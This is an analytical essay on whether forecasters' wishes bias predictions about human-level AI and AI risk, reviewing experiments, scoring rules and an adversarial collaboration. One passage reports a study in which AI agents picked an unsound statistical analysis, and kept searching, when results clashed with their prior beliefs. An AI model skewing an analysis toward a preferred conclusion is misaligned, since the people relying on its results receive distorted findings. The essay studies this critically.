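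Knowledge can't explain this result, because the students didn't choose their roles, and pride can't either, because a high wheat price doesn't flatter anybody. The gap also doesn't seem to come from students who thought the task impossible and simply named a pleasant number, because those who believed that market prices are predictable showed a gap about twice as large as the others did (£613 against £292, though chance could account for the difference). Mayraz assigned roles to 12 whole sessions but did the statistics as if he had assigned them to individuals. This weakness probably matters little, because the students worked alone at their screens.

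The gap was £635 on the charts that students found hardest to read and £269 on the others. This fits a model in which people multiply the honest probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with what they would gain from it:

believed probability ∝ honest probability × *e*^(*ψ* × gain)

The number *ψ* measures how wishful a person is. It is zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist. To apply the model to AI, suppose that someone cares only about whether HLMI arrives before they die and, purely for illustration, that their wish doubles the odds they give it. An unbiased estimate of 30 per cent would become 46 per cent, while 1 per cent would become only 2 and 99 per cent would become 99.5. Wishes distort forecasts most where the evidence leaves the question open, and few questions are as open as when HLMI will arrive.

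Whether the model applies to so large a prize is another matter. The students could earn about £12 from the price of wheat, and the experiment had too few sessions with lower stakes to show whether the bias grows with the stakes. (Paying more for accuracy did not reduce it, which bears on the question of whether payments can cure bias.)

An experimenter can't randomly assign people a wish to live forever, but could randomly assign them a financial stake in the outcome they forecast. Some AI researchers would get a contract that pays if AI passes a certain test by 2028, others would get one that pays if it doesn't, and both groups would then give a forecast. Employees of AI companies who hold shares already have a similar stake, but they chose where to work, so it wasn't randomly assigned. The experiment would show whether researchers are as easily swayed as students, but not how much the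 hopes they already have sway them.

### Football fans and marked cards

Sports fans have strong wishes and find out every week whether their predictions were right. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions from fans of America's National Football League in each week of the 2008 season and paid them for accuracy. The fans overrated their own teams all season, and by as much after four months as after four weeks. Their picks became more accurate over the same period, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Irrational Optimism*, but what they learned didn't reduce their optimism about their own teams. In *Is optimism real?*, Simmons and Massey found the same kind of optimism when a correct pick was worth $50 instead of $5.

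Fans weren't assigned their teams at random, so it is harder to rule out knowledge as the cause of their optimism than it was for the Farmers and Bakers. But if supporters of each team in a match give their own side a 65 per cent chance of winning, at least one group is wrong, however much both have read. Massey and colleagues used variation in who was playing and which team fans preferred to argue that desire caused the optimism. Close attention may also contribute. Reporters who cover a single team tend to be too optimistic about it as well, perhaps because they see every improvement at their own club and forget that the opponents are improving too. AI researchers are in a similar position when they judge their own branch of the field.

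Many people who dread powerful AI expect it about as soon as enthusiasts do, as if rival football supporters were predicting the same winner. Their agreement on early dates looks more like the result of shared information, or a shared mistake, than of wishful thinking. It isn't conclusive, since campaigners against AI have their own reasons to say that time is short.

Football also makes wishful thinking look more reliable than it is. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the experimental evidence for desirability bias, the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it. Its meta-analysis covered only experiments in which the researchers controlled how desirable an outcome was and the subjects could not influence whether it happened (Windschitl, 2010). The bias was clearest when people had to predict, yes or no, whether a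 chance event would happen, such as drawing a marked card that won them money. The evidence was much weaker when people stated a probability instead. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, treat this difference as important.

The difference makes sense, because someone who must answer yes or no at even odds can choose the answer they like and be just as likely to be right, whereas someone who may answer "50 per cent" doesn't have to choose. A chief executive who announces that AI will do most office work by 2030 is making a yes-or-no prediction, while respondents to the ESPAI give probabilities and dates. So wishes probably affect the headline predictions more than the surveys. I wouldn't conclude much more than that from the review, because a pack of cards has known odds and HLMI doesn't. AI researchers can also influence what they are predicting, and a bias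 about one's own work may be quite different from a bias about cards.

Wanting something can also make people less optimistic about getting it. Krizan and Windschitl discuss cases of this, such as when people brace for disappointment. An ageing researcher who badly wants to see thinking machines might predict a late date to avoid getting his hopes up.

People's beliefs can also be biased by other people's wishful bets. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) calls the earlier evidence for wishful beliefs "weak and controversial" but the evidence for wishful betting strong. People bet more money on outcomes they want, even when their stated beliefs look sound. In two experiments with laboratory markets, other traders took those bets as a sign of good information, and their own beliefs became biased. An outsider who reasons that investors wouldn't spend so much on AI unless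 they knew something may be making the same mistake.

### Why different beliefs can look like different wishes

Experiments on political bias often give both parties the same evidence and find that each side trusts it more when it suits them. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object that this needn't reflect a political motive. Democrats and Republicans already held different beliefs before the experiment, and a person who cares only about the truth should be suspicious of a source that contradicts what she has reason to believe. If a thermometer in Edinburgh reads 45 degrees Celsius in January, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Randomly assigning the evidence doesn't solve this problem, because evidence that conflicts with people's wishes usually conflicts with their earlier beliefs too.

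The effect can be very large. Suppose a source is equally likely to be always right or always wrong, and it announces that HLMI will arrive before 2050. An enthusiast who already gave that an 80 per cent chance should now think it 80 per cent likely that the source is reliable. A sceptic who gave it 20 per cent should think it 20 per cent likely. Their trust in the source differs by 60 points after the same message, though neither has reasoned badly.

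Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a neat way out, which is to build the message around each person's own belief. His experiment worked like this:

1. The subject guesses a number, such as the American murder rate in 2016, and chooses the guess so that the truth is equally likely to be above or below it. This is the median of what she believes.
2. The computer picks one of two sources at random. "True News" is always right and "Fake News" is always wrong. She isn't told which one she has.
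3. The source announces that the answer is greater than her guess, or that it is less.
4. She states the probability that the message came from True News, and earns more, on average, if she states what she really believes.

She has just said that "greater" and "less" are equally likely to be true, so neither message tells her anything about the source. If she began by thinking that the two sources were equally likely, she should still think so, whichever message she gets. A Democrat who guessed low and a Republican who guessed high are now in the same position, because each hears about their own guess. In terms of odds:

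odds that the source is honest = odds beforehand × weight of the evidence × weight of the wish

The design sets the weight of the evidence to exactly 1, so that anything left over is the wish.

Thaler ran this experiment in 2018 with American adults recruited online, 987 of whom passed his attention checks. On nine political topics, they rated messages that favoured their own party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, or about 62 per cent against 53, based on the overall average. Weak extra evidence for the favourable messages would have had the same effect, making their odds of being true about 1.45 times those of the unfavourable ones. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics, was wider among strong partisans, and appeared again in a new sample a year later. Ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States,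 fell in between.

The subjects also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. This odd result follows from the design. If wishing has already pushed someone's guess too high, True News will tell her that the answer is lower, which she doesn't want to hear.

The method depends on people's first guesses being their honest medians. If they hadn't thought properly about the first guess, the second screen might have prompted them to, and this might have led them towards their party's view. Thaler found no sign that they thought longer about messages they liked (14.6 seconds, against 14.8 for the others). They also weren't just expressing support for their party. Half of them could revise their guess, and they moved it more readily in their party's direction, whereas someone who only wanted to make a political statement would have made it in the first guess. The method can't separate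 a strong wish from weak resistance to wishful thinking, because it measures only the product of the two.

The prior-belief objection doesn't apply to this experiment, or to the wheat-price experiment, where assigning roles at random meant that Farmers and Bakers initially held the same beliefs on average. It somewhat weakens the football studies, and it means we can't infer motives from a correlation in the ESPAI.

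In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler then used the method on news that is good for the world but unrelated to politics or the subject's own standing.

In one experiment, more than 1,500 people judged messages about cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness, and they showed no bias towards good news. The experiment was precise enough to rule out a bias even a third as large as the one for politics and self-image.

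This matters for AI because people's hopes for it are of different kinds. Someone who wants HLMI because it would cure other people's diseases is in roughly the same position as those subjects, and may be unlikely to fool himself. A wish to escape one's own death, or to see one's life's work vindicated, is much closer to the self-image that did bias people. The wish for AI successors is harder to classify, because it is about the good of the universe but has also become part of some successionists' identity, much as a party is part of a partisan's.

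### A proposal for dates of HLMI

The same method could be used on AI experts. What follows is a proposal, with invented people and numbers.

Ines would love to see HLMI in her lifetime, and Jonas would rather it never came. Each names a year that HLMI is as likely to arrive before as after. Ines says 2045 and Jonas says 2070. A source that may or may not be honest then tells each of them either that HLMI will arrive before the year they named or that it will arrive after.

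| | Stated median | Average trust in "earlier" | Average trust in "later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone without a motive | any year | 50% | 50% |
| People like Ines | 2045 | 55% | 46% |
| People like Jonas | 2070 | 46% | 55% |

Only the gap between the last two columns matters, not the 25 years between Ines and Jonas. That gap should change direction when the wish does.

Nobody knows when HLMI will arrive. The experimenter could ask people to imagine a source that does, but then couldn't pay them for good answers. A better stand-in is an existing number that isn't public yet, such as the combined date from a survey round that AI Impacts has finished but not published. However, that tests what experts want their colleagues to think, which is not quite the same as when they want HLMI to arrive. Unpublished scores of a new AI system on a hard test would be closer to the real subject, and experts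 clearly care about those.

A second worry is that a person's median year may depend on how the question is worded, since the ESPAI's two forms of the timing question produced very different dates. Someone led by the wording to give an early year may feel on reflection that "later" is more likely, and would then trust that message more even without wishing for a later date. This should affect Ines and Jonas alike, so comparing the two groups removes most of the effect. People who think HLMI will probably never happen have no median year, so they could not take part.

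The experimenter also needs to know what each person wants, preferably from a questionnaire given some weeks earlier. It should include separate questions about which answer would please them and which would make them look right, since a campaigner who has publicly warned of a 2028 date may dread an early date even though their reputation depends on it.

If experts' answers vary about as much as those of Thaler's subjects, about 300 people with a clear wish would usually be enough to detect a gap of 9 points. Detecting a gap of 3 points would require about 2,700, roughly the number of people who took the 2023 ESPAI.

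### Reminders of death

Psychologists can study the fear of dying more directly by reminding people of death. According to terror management theory, people hold off that fear by clinging to beliefs that promise literal or symbolic immortality, so a reminder should make them cling harder. In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about their own death or about something harmless, and then judge two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. The students who had written about death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues reviewed 277 experiments of this kind and found a substantial average effect.

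Many Labs 4, a project led by Richard Klein, then repeated the 1994 experiment. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, and others worked from the published description. The final paper, from 2022, covers 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants. It found no effect with or without the advice.

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, had replied to an earlier draft that covered 21 laboratories. They argued that the team had departed from its registered plan by including samples that were too small, and that without those samples the effect appeared where laboratories had followed the original researchers' advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data under many rules for whom to include. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, and their estimates of its size ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 standard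 deviations. The reply was a fair criticism of the draft, but it doesn't show that the effect is large.

An effect that small would be nearly useless for studying AI forecasts. Detecting a shift of 0.18 standard deviations in experts' dates would take about 500 people in each group, and detecting a shift of 0.03 would take nearly 18,000. A null result wouldn't rule out the immortality motive, either. Kurzweil, for example, has been planning for decades not to die, so a short writing exercise would hardly make him think about death more than he already does.

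Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who were more anxious about death were more accepting of mind uploading, presented in a story about a scientist who copies his mind into a machine. Familiarity with science fiction also predicted approval. These are again correlations, and they concern whether people find uploading acceptable, not when they expect it to be possible. Someone can approve of uploading and still think it is centuries away.

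Fear of something more immediate does seem to distort judgement. In the first of four experiments in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) paid people to say which of two kinds of pattern they saw on a screen, after warning them that one kind could bring a mild electric shock. People were worse at recognising that kind. If dread of AI works in the same way, it should lower estimates of the danger. The desire for comfort would then explain some very low estimates better than the very high ones. But the subjects couldn't prevent the shock by recognising the pattern, while people who fear AI often believe that warning others will help, which gives them a reason to look for danger.

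### Watching how an analyst searches

AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, leave a record of when they stopped checking their work and why, which forecasters rarely do. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) used these records to look for the difference between a prior belief and a motive. "Motive" here means the goal of protecting a belief the agent already has, and doesn't imply that the agent longs for anything.

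Four agents first compared several claims, and all judged alcohol a more likely cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination. They then analysed invented health records for 20,000 people. The numbers were identical in every run, but the exposure was labelled alcohol in some runs and vaccination in others. The exposure did cause cancer in these data, as a sound analysis would show. Adjusting for things measured after the exposure was unsound and made the harm look smaller.

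Claude Opus 4.8 settled on the unsound analysis in 6 per cent of the alcohol runs and 66 per cent of the vaccination runs. After running the sound analysis, it issued about one more command when the label was alcohol and the result was the one it expected, but more than four when the label was vaccination and the result was not.

That could still reflect the agent's beliefs about alcohol and vaccines, so Yang reversed the data. In the new version the exposure was harmless, but the unsound analysis made it look harmful. An agent with a standing reason to adjust the vaccination data that way should have kept doing so. Instead, three of the four agents now searched longer under the alcohol label, though the difference for Claude was tiny. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show the reversal. GLM-5.2 chose the unsound analysis in 20 per cent of alcohol runs and never for vaccination. Yang calls this "suggestive"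 evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems the right strength.

I doubt that the reversal rules out honest reasoning. An analyst who is unsure which method is right, but has good grounds to think vaccines don't cause cancer, can reasonably take a shocking result as a sign that the method is faulty. She will then prefer whichever method gives the believable answer, so her preference will reverse when the data do. The follow-up runs are stronger evidence. Their instructions spelled out the aim of the analysis and which measurements came after the exposure, so a bad choice of method was much harder to justify. Yet a gap of 54 points remained between GLM-5.2's conclusions about alcohol and vaccination, down from 88.

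A version for people would give AI researchers test scores to extrapolate and record every curve they try. A questionable step, such as dropping an inconvenient year, would make the forecast date earlier with one set of scores and later with another. Because prior beliefs could also influence these choices, the analyst should compare researchers who began with the same date for HLMI but differ in how much they want it. If those who want it most drop the year only when that makes the date earlier, their prior beliefs can't easily explain why.

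### Who has taken part so far

None of the subjects in these experiments were AI experts. They were students, football fans, American adults recruited online and, in Yang's case, AI systems. The ESPAI's randomised wordings come closest to an experiment on experts, but they test the effect of wording, not of wishes. The results from these other groups show that wishes can bias an estimate by a modest amount when the truth is unclear. Experts might be less prone to this bias because they know more, though caring more could also make them more prone to it. The fans became better forecasters without becoming less hopeful, which suggests that knowledge alone may not be much protection.

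## Do payments, scoring rules and outside forecasters reduce bias?

If knowing more doesn't stop people from forecasting what they want, paying them for accuracy might. Payment needs care, because one obvious scheme rewards people for misreporting what they believe. Organisers can also look for forecasters who have less to gain from a particular answer.

### Why honesty can pay

A payment rule can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Under one such rule, forecasters lose a dollar for every percentage point between their forecast and the outcome, which counts as 100 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30 per cent chance expects to lose $42 if she says so (a 30 per cent chance of losing $70 and a 70 per cent chance of losing $30), but only $30 if she says zero.

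Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters expect to do best by stating exactly what they believe. The Brier score is proper because it squares the gap between forecast and outcome. If *p* is the probability she believes and *q* the one she states, then

expected penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Her stated forecast *q* does not affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* equals her belief *p*. If she believes the probability is 30 per cent, saying 50 per cent adds 0.04 to her expected penalty and saying zero adds 0.09.

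A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report the probability she believes, but it doesn't make that belief accurate. If wishful thinking has already raised her estimate from 30 to 46 per cent, she will honestly report 46 and expect a good score. Payment can reduce this bias only if the prospect of losing money makes her think harder before she settles on a belief.

The Brier score also gives forecasters little incentive to report tiny probabilities honestly. Someone who believes an event has a 0.1 per cent chance but reports 1 per cent adds only 0.000081 to their expected penalty. If a perfect forecast earned $100 and the worst possible one earned nothing, that exaggeration would lower expected earnings by less than a cent. Tournaments that give a prize only to the winner can weaken the incentive further, because an entrant among hundreds may have a better chance of winning with a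 bold guess than with an honest forecast.

### What payment did to partisan answers

American unemployment fell from 7.1 per cent in 1980 to 5.5 per cent in 1988, under a Republican president. In a 1988 national survey, over 80 per cent of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, compared with about 30 per cent of strong Democrats. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2013), a draft of an article published in 2015, tested whether partisans believe the answers they give to such questions.

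In two surveys, nationally representative samples answered five questions about the economy, including the unemployment rate and the federal debt. The 2004 survey had 618 participants, and a random subset could earn $1 for each correct answer. The 2008 survey had 1,511 participants, a third of whom could earn $2 per correct answer. Another third got no money but read a message, partly in red type, about how much the research depended on accurate answers. The rest answered as in an ordinary survey.

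The money and the message each cut the gap between the parties by about half. Respondents got their version of the survey at random, so the groups knew the same things on average, and the extra disagreement in the ordinary survey can't have come from different information. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as matters of opinion unless something motivates them to do otherwise.

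*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which small payments for correct answers also shrank the partisan gap. Paying people to admit that they didn't know shrank it further, so some of the disagreement had come from people who didn't know the answer and guessed in their party's favour. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* calls it "cheerleading" when respondents believe one answer but give another to support their party.

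So part of the gap came from people giving answers they didn't believe, but the experiments don't show exactly how much. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume it is bad under a Republican president, and a $2 payment may make her think again, changing her belief as well as her answer. The half of the gap that remained may also include insincere answers, since some partisans would give up $2 to criticise a president.

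AI surveys could contain cheerleading too. AI Impacts offered researchers $50 in 2023 whatever they answered, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent to express alarm, or at zero to express contempt, lost no money. AI Impacts could pay a random half of its next respondents for accuracy on milestones due within a year. If hopeful and worried researchers disagreed less about those milestones in the paid half than in the other half, some of their usual disagreement would be insincere. Payment seems to reduce sincere bias less. Mayraz's students stayed just as wishful about wheat prices when they were paid more for accuracy, and the football fans stayed optimistic when a correct pick earned $50.

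The unpaid message could be used for questions about 2100, where nobody can pay for accuracy in time, but only without its promise that respondents would see at the end how many answers they had got right. The experiment doesn't show how well the message would work without that promise.

### When nobody can collect

The proof that honesty pays under the Brier score assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. Suppose that it is worth *w* times as much if the event happens. Her best answer is then

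*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

which equals her real belief, when she is uncertain, only if *w* is 1. For human extinction *w* is zero, because nobody will be left to spend the money. The best answer is therefore zero, even for someone who thinks extinction 99 per cent likely.

Forecasters would still be alive to collect their payments after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrived, but the money could be worth more or less to them. Suppose a forecaster thinks HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving. If it would make everyone so rich that a dollar mattered half as much to her, she would do best to report 33 per cent. If it would put her out of work and make a dollar matter twice as much, she would do best to report 67 per cent.

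Payments are also a weaker incentive the later they arrive. At 5 per cent interest, a promise of $100 in 2047 is worth about $36 in 2026. A promise of $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3, and most of today's researchers will not be alive to receive it.

People who disagree about extinction can get round part of the problem with a loan. The sceptic gives the worried person $100 now, and she repays $200 in ten years if humans still exist. Accepting the loan is some evidence that she believes her forecast, but the terms amount to interest of about 7 per cent a year, a rate many people pay without expecting extinction.

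### Paying before the outcome is known

Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn money for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group answering the same question. If the groups can't confer and each believes the other is trying to be accurate, the evidence about the question is a good guide to the other group's forecast. The organisers can pay everybody as soon as both groups have answered, which is why the XPT used the method for its questions about the distant future.

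Paying forecasters to predict another group's answer stops rewarding the truth when a forecaster knows something that the other group doesn't. Suppose a researcher has tested an unreleased system and raised her estimate of the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2035 from 20 to 60 per cent. The other group hasn't seen the system and will probably say about 20, so she earns most by saying 20 as well. Similarly, a forecaster who notices that everyone in the field is too hopeful earns more by making his own forecast equally hopeful. Forecasters may also converge on a number that everyone has seen in the news, even if it is inaccurate.

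Organisers could pair groups with opposite hopes and have enthusiasts predict what sceptics would say. This would stop people from profiting by repeating their own side's opinion, but organisers would then be paying them to know their opponents' opinion, which may be just as wrong.

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, also needs no outcome. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

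score for an answer = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Respondents earn further points for accurately predicting what share of people will give each answer. Suppose 40 per cent say that HLMI will arrive by 2050, but respondents typically expected only 25 per cent to say so. A "yes" answer scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or +0.47 with natural logarithms, and a "no" answer scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22, so a minority answer can score higher than the majority answer.

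The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes "yes" will expect more people to say "yes" than someone who believes "no". She therefore thinks the group as a whole underestimates how many people will say "yes", so she expects her real opinion to score well.

The proof requires many respondents who expect one another to be honest. They must also have started from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have learned since, which is doubtful for people who disagree about AI. Even if these conditions hold, the method rewards sincere belief, even when it is wishful. If 40 per cent say "yes" because they want HLMI, and the others underestimate how many will, those who said "yes" earn the bonus. A group of enthusiasts who secretly agreed to say "yes" regardless of what they believed could earn it too.

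Short-run indicators allow forecasts to be scored against actual events. Forecasters agree on events that would make a distant outcome more or less likely and that can be checked by 2030, for example. An ordinary proper scoring rule then rewards accurate forecasts of those events. But nobody can score the link between the indicator and the distant outcome, and the XPT's participants often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about 2100. Indicators that would change anyone's mind are also hard to find.

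### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the XPT. The other eleven were worried about AI and were mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found this group with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and supports work on AI risk.

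The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, rather than for accuracy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays on the case for concern and could question specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts.

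The main forecast was of an "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The definition excluded outcomes in which humans lost control but survived.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
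| World economy grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides barely converged, and not all of the change came from argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to pay attention.

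The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. The strongest was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the typical pairing of a sceptic with a worried participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the disagreement from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 per cent.

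The figure is this small partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic whose current estimate is 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it above 1 per cent, because the average of their expected future estimates would then exceed 0.1 per cent. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent, if METR found these abilities, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1 per cent chance. Most of the expected convergence would come from the worried group lowering their estimates slightly if 2030 passed without one.

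One of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than simply follow the crowd, though the study can't separate the two. As a test of who is right, the question has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, because peers can all be wrong together. The answer could also widen the disagreement. One worried participant, who put the risk at 30 per cent, would have dropped to 15 if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, but risen to about 34 if they didn't. A sceptic whose estimate was 0.0000001 per cent would not have changed it either way. Both thought the researchers unlikely to change their minds that much, so the two estimates would probably end up further apart.

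### Motive or background assumptions?

Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that something other than argument, such as motivated reasoning, kept the views from converging. The participants' failure to persuade each other isn't much evidence of that. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that they rarely gave up their original theory. About 34 per cent said that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and most of the others said it was complicated.

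People new to a subject change their estimates more easily. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people answered the extinction question before and after a talk and discussion lasting about an hour. Their average estimate rose by 6 percentage points, and by 12 among those who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. People who already know an argument have had a chance to take it into account, so hearing it again shouldn't change their estimates much. But we can't tell from these figures whether the experts had already considered the arguments or were just stubborn, and the newcomers may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

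Theory gives a reason to expect thoughtful people to converge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical prior beliefs can't knowingly disagree. Once everyone knows everyone else's probability, and knows that the others know theirs, the probabilities must be the same. The paper also notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic. Rational people who start from different priors can go on disagreeing.

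The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants gave such arguments more weight, and began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Starting from these different assumptions, the two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond.

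They had also understood each other. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other side had written. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper, sorts the premises in a popular podcast's debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. By those categories, the institute's participants disagreed mostly about causal premises, not about whether extinction would be bad.

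Several results are hard to explain by motive alone. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance to AI that outperforms people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100, which they should not have done if they rejected the danger because they wanted humans to remain unique. Three of the worried participants lowered their estimates because of good news about regulation, which they should have resisted if they were attached to disaster. Both camps were also split on whether very rapid economic growth would make catastrophe more likely, though people who were only defending a side would probably have agreed on what helped it. Five people on each side thought growth would raise the risk, while six of the worried participants and two sceptics thought it would lower it.

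The remaining disagreement therefore looks more like a difference in background assumptions than a result of motive, but motives could have influenced which assumptions people held. Someone who finds talk of doom embarrassing may be drawn to the premise that the world changes slowly, and someone whose friends all work on AI safety may find the comparison with extinct mammals more natural. The project measured people's beliefs and their stated reasons, but not what they wanted. The worried group also came through a network of people who share its concerns, and the sceptics mostly belonged to another close community.

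### Forecasters with less to gain

Superforecasters have no career in AI to protect, which removes one source of bias. Their own lifespans could still bias them, as could concern for a reputation for level-headedness that a forecast of doom might damage. They may also lack relevant knowledge. One sceptic in the collaboration, asked about the future price of computing power, wrote, "I’m operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". In the XPT, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests more than the experts did.

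Superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions with shorter horizons than whether AI will replace humans. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting covers geopolitical events up to two years ahead. In one comparison that showed superforecasters' skill, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Over seven months, it is usually a good strategy to assume that things will stay roughly as they are. Forecasters who have succeeded this way have learned a habit that leads them to expect slow change from AI, even if they have no selfish reason to expect it.

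Language models have no lifespan or pension that could bias their forecasts. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the ESPAI's general extinction question. Their median answer was a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The researchers' answers in 2023 varied five times as much.

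Close agreement among the 241 models is less impressive than it would be among 241 independent forecasters, because the models learned from much of the same text, including text about what experts think. About 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk therefore thinks it unlikely that the models made independent judgements, and more plausible that their answers reflect an average of human writing, shaped by how developers trained them to respond. The models didn't copy researchers' answers exactly, since the researchers' median for the same wording in 2023 was 5 per cent.

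The effect of extra reasoning suggests the same thing. When Kauk set models to reason for longer, their best estimates hardly changed, though the upper end of their stated range rose by a few points. If the models were working the number out, we would expect longer reasoning to change it more often. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Price roughly tracks ability, so the higher estimates may come from assessing the danger better, or just from training on more of what people have written about it.

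Developers' motives can also affect a chatbot's forecasts through training. A company that sells a chatbot has reason to want an answer on extinction that neither frightens customers nor sounds complacent, and 10 per cent meets both aims fairly well. The developer need not have aimed for that number, since general training to sound measured could produce it. Having no personal stake doesn't guarantee even-handed analysis either. Some of Yang's agents searched longer after finding results that contradicted their prior beliefs.

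Kauk suggests checking whether the models give the same answers when developers leave published estimates out of the training text. Scoring the models on events due within months would be easier and would show whether they can forecast AI at all, but not whether their 10 per cent estimate for extinction is any more accurate than the surveys it may have come from.

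## How much should a forecaster's motive count against the forecast?

Most readers encounter forecasts in news stories, where no scoring rule applies and there is often a hint that the forecaster has something to gain. Critics then say that forecasters believe their predictions only because they want them to come true. Defenders reply that this is the genetic fallacy, which treats a claim's origin as proof that it is false. Ray Kurzweil's wish to live forever has no effect on what medicine will achieve by 2032, so it doesn't prove that his date is wrong.

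But the origin of a belief can still matter. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory is both part of the cause of his belief and his evidence for it. Suppose instead that White believed it only because he had bet on a boy. The child might still be a boy, but nobody should take White's word for it, because he would have said the same if the child were a girl.

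A belief partly caused by bias can even be knowledge. *In Defense of Bias* (2025) argues that such "biased knowing" is possible, and its example is our rejection of sceptical hypotheses, such as the idea that all our experience is an illusion. Hardly anyone considers that idea with an open mind, but on this view people still know it is false.

### Testimony and arguments

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses "debunking" to mean discounting what people say because they are biased. It moves from a "Bias Premise", that someone is biased about a claim, to a "Debunking Conclusion", that we have reason to trust that person's report less. This conclusion doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Ballantyne defines bias as a tendency to go wrong, so a biased person may be right on any given occasion.

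Readers don't need to trust an expert whose argument they can check. Anyone can redo Hans Moravec's calculations about the retina or dispute Richard Sutton's four steps to succession, whatever the two men hope for. But motive still matters for anything readers can't check, such as which results were left out. If an enthusiast gives an AI system twenty tests and publishes only the four it passed, the four results will be genuine, but a reader who checks only those will think too highly of the system. Many arguments about AI also contain a number that somebody had to guess, such as how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. That number is testimony, even within a calculation, so the motive of whoever chose it matters.

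### How much a motive takes away

How strongly testimony supports a claim depends on how much more likely the expert is to say it if it is true:

weight of testimony = chance of saying it if true ÷ chance of saying it if false

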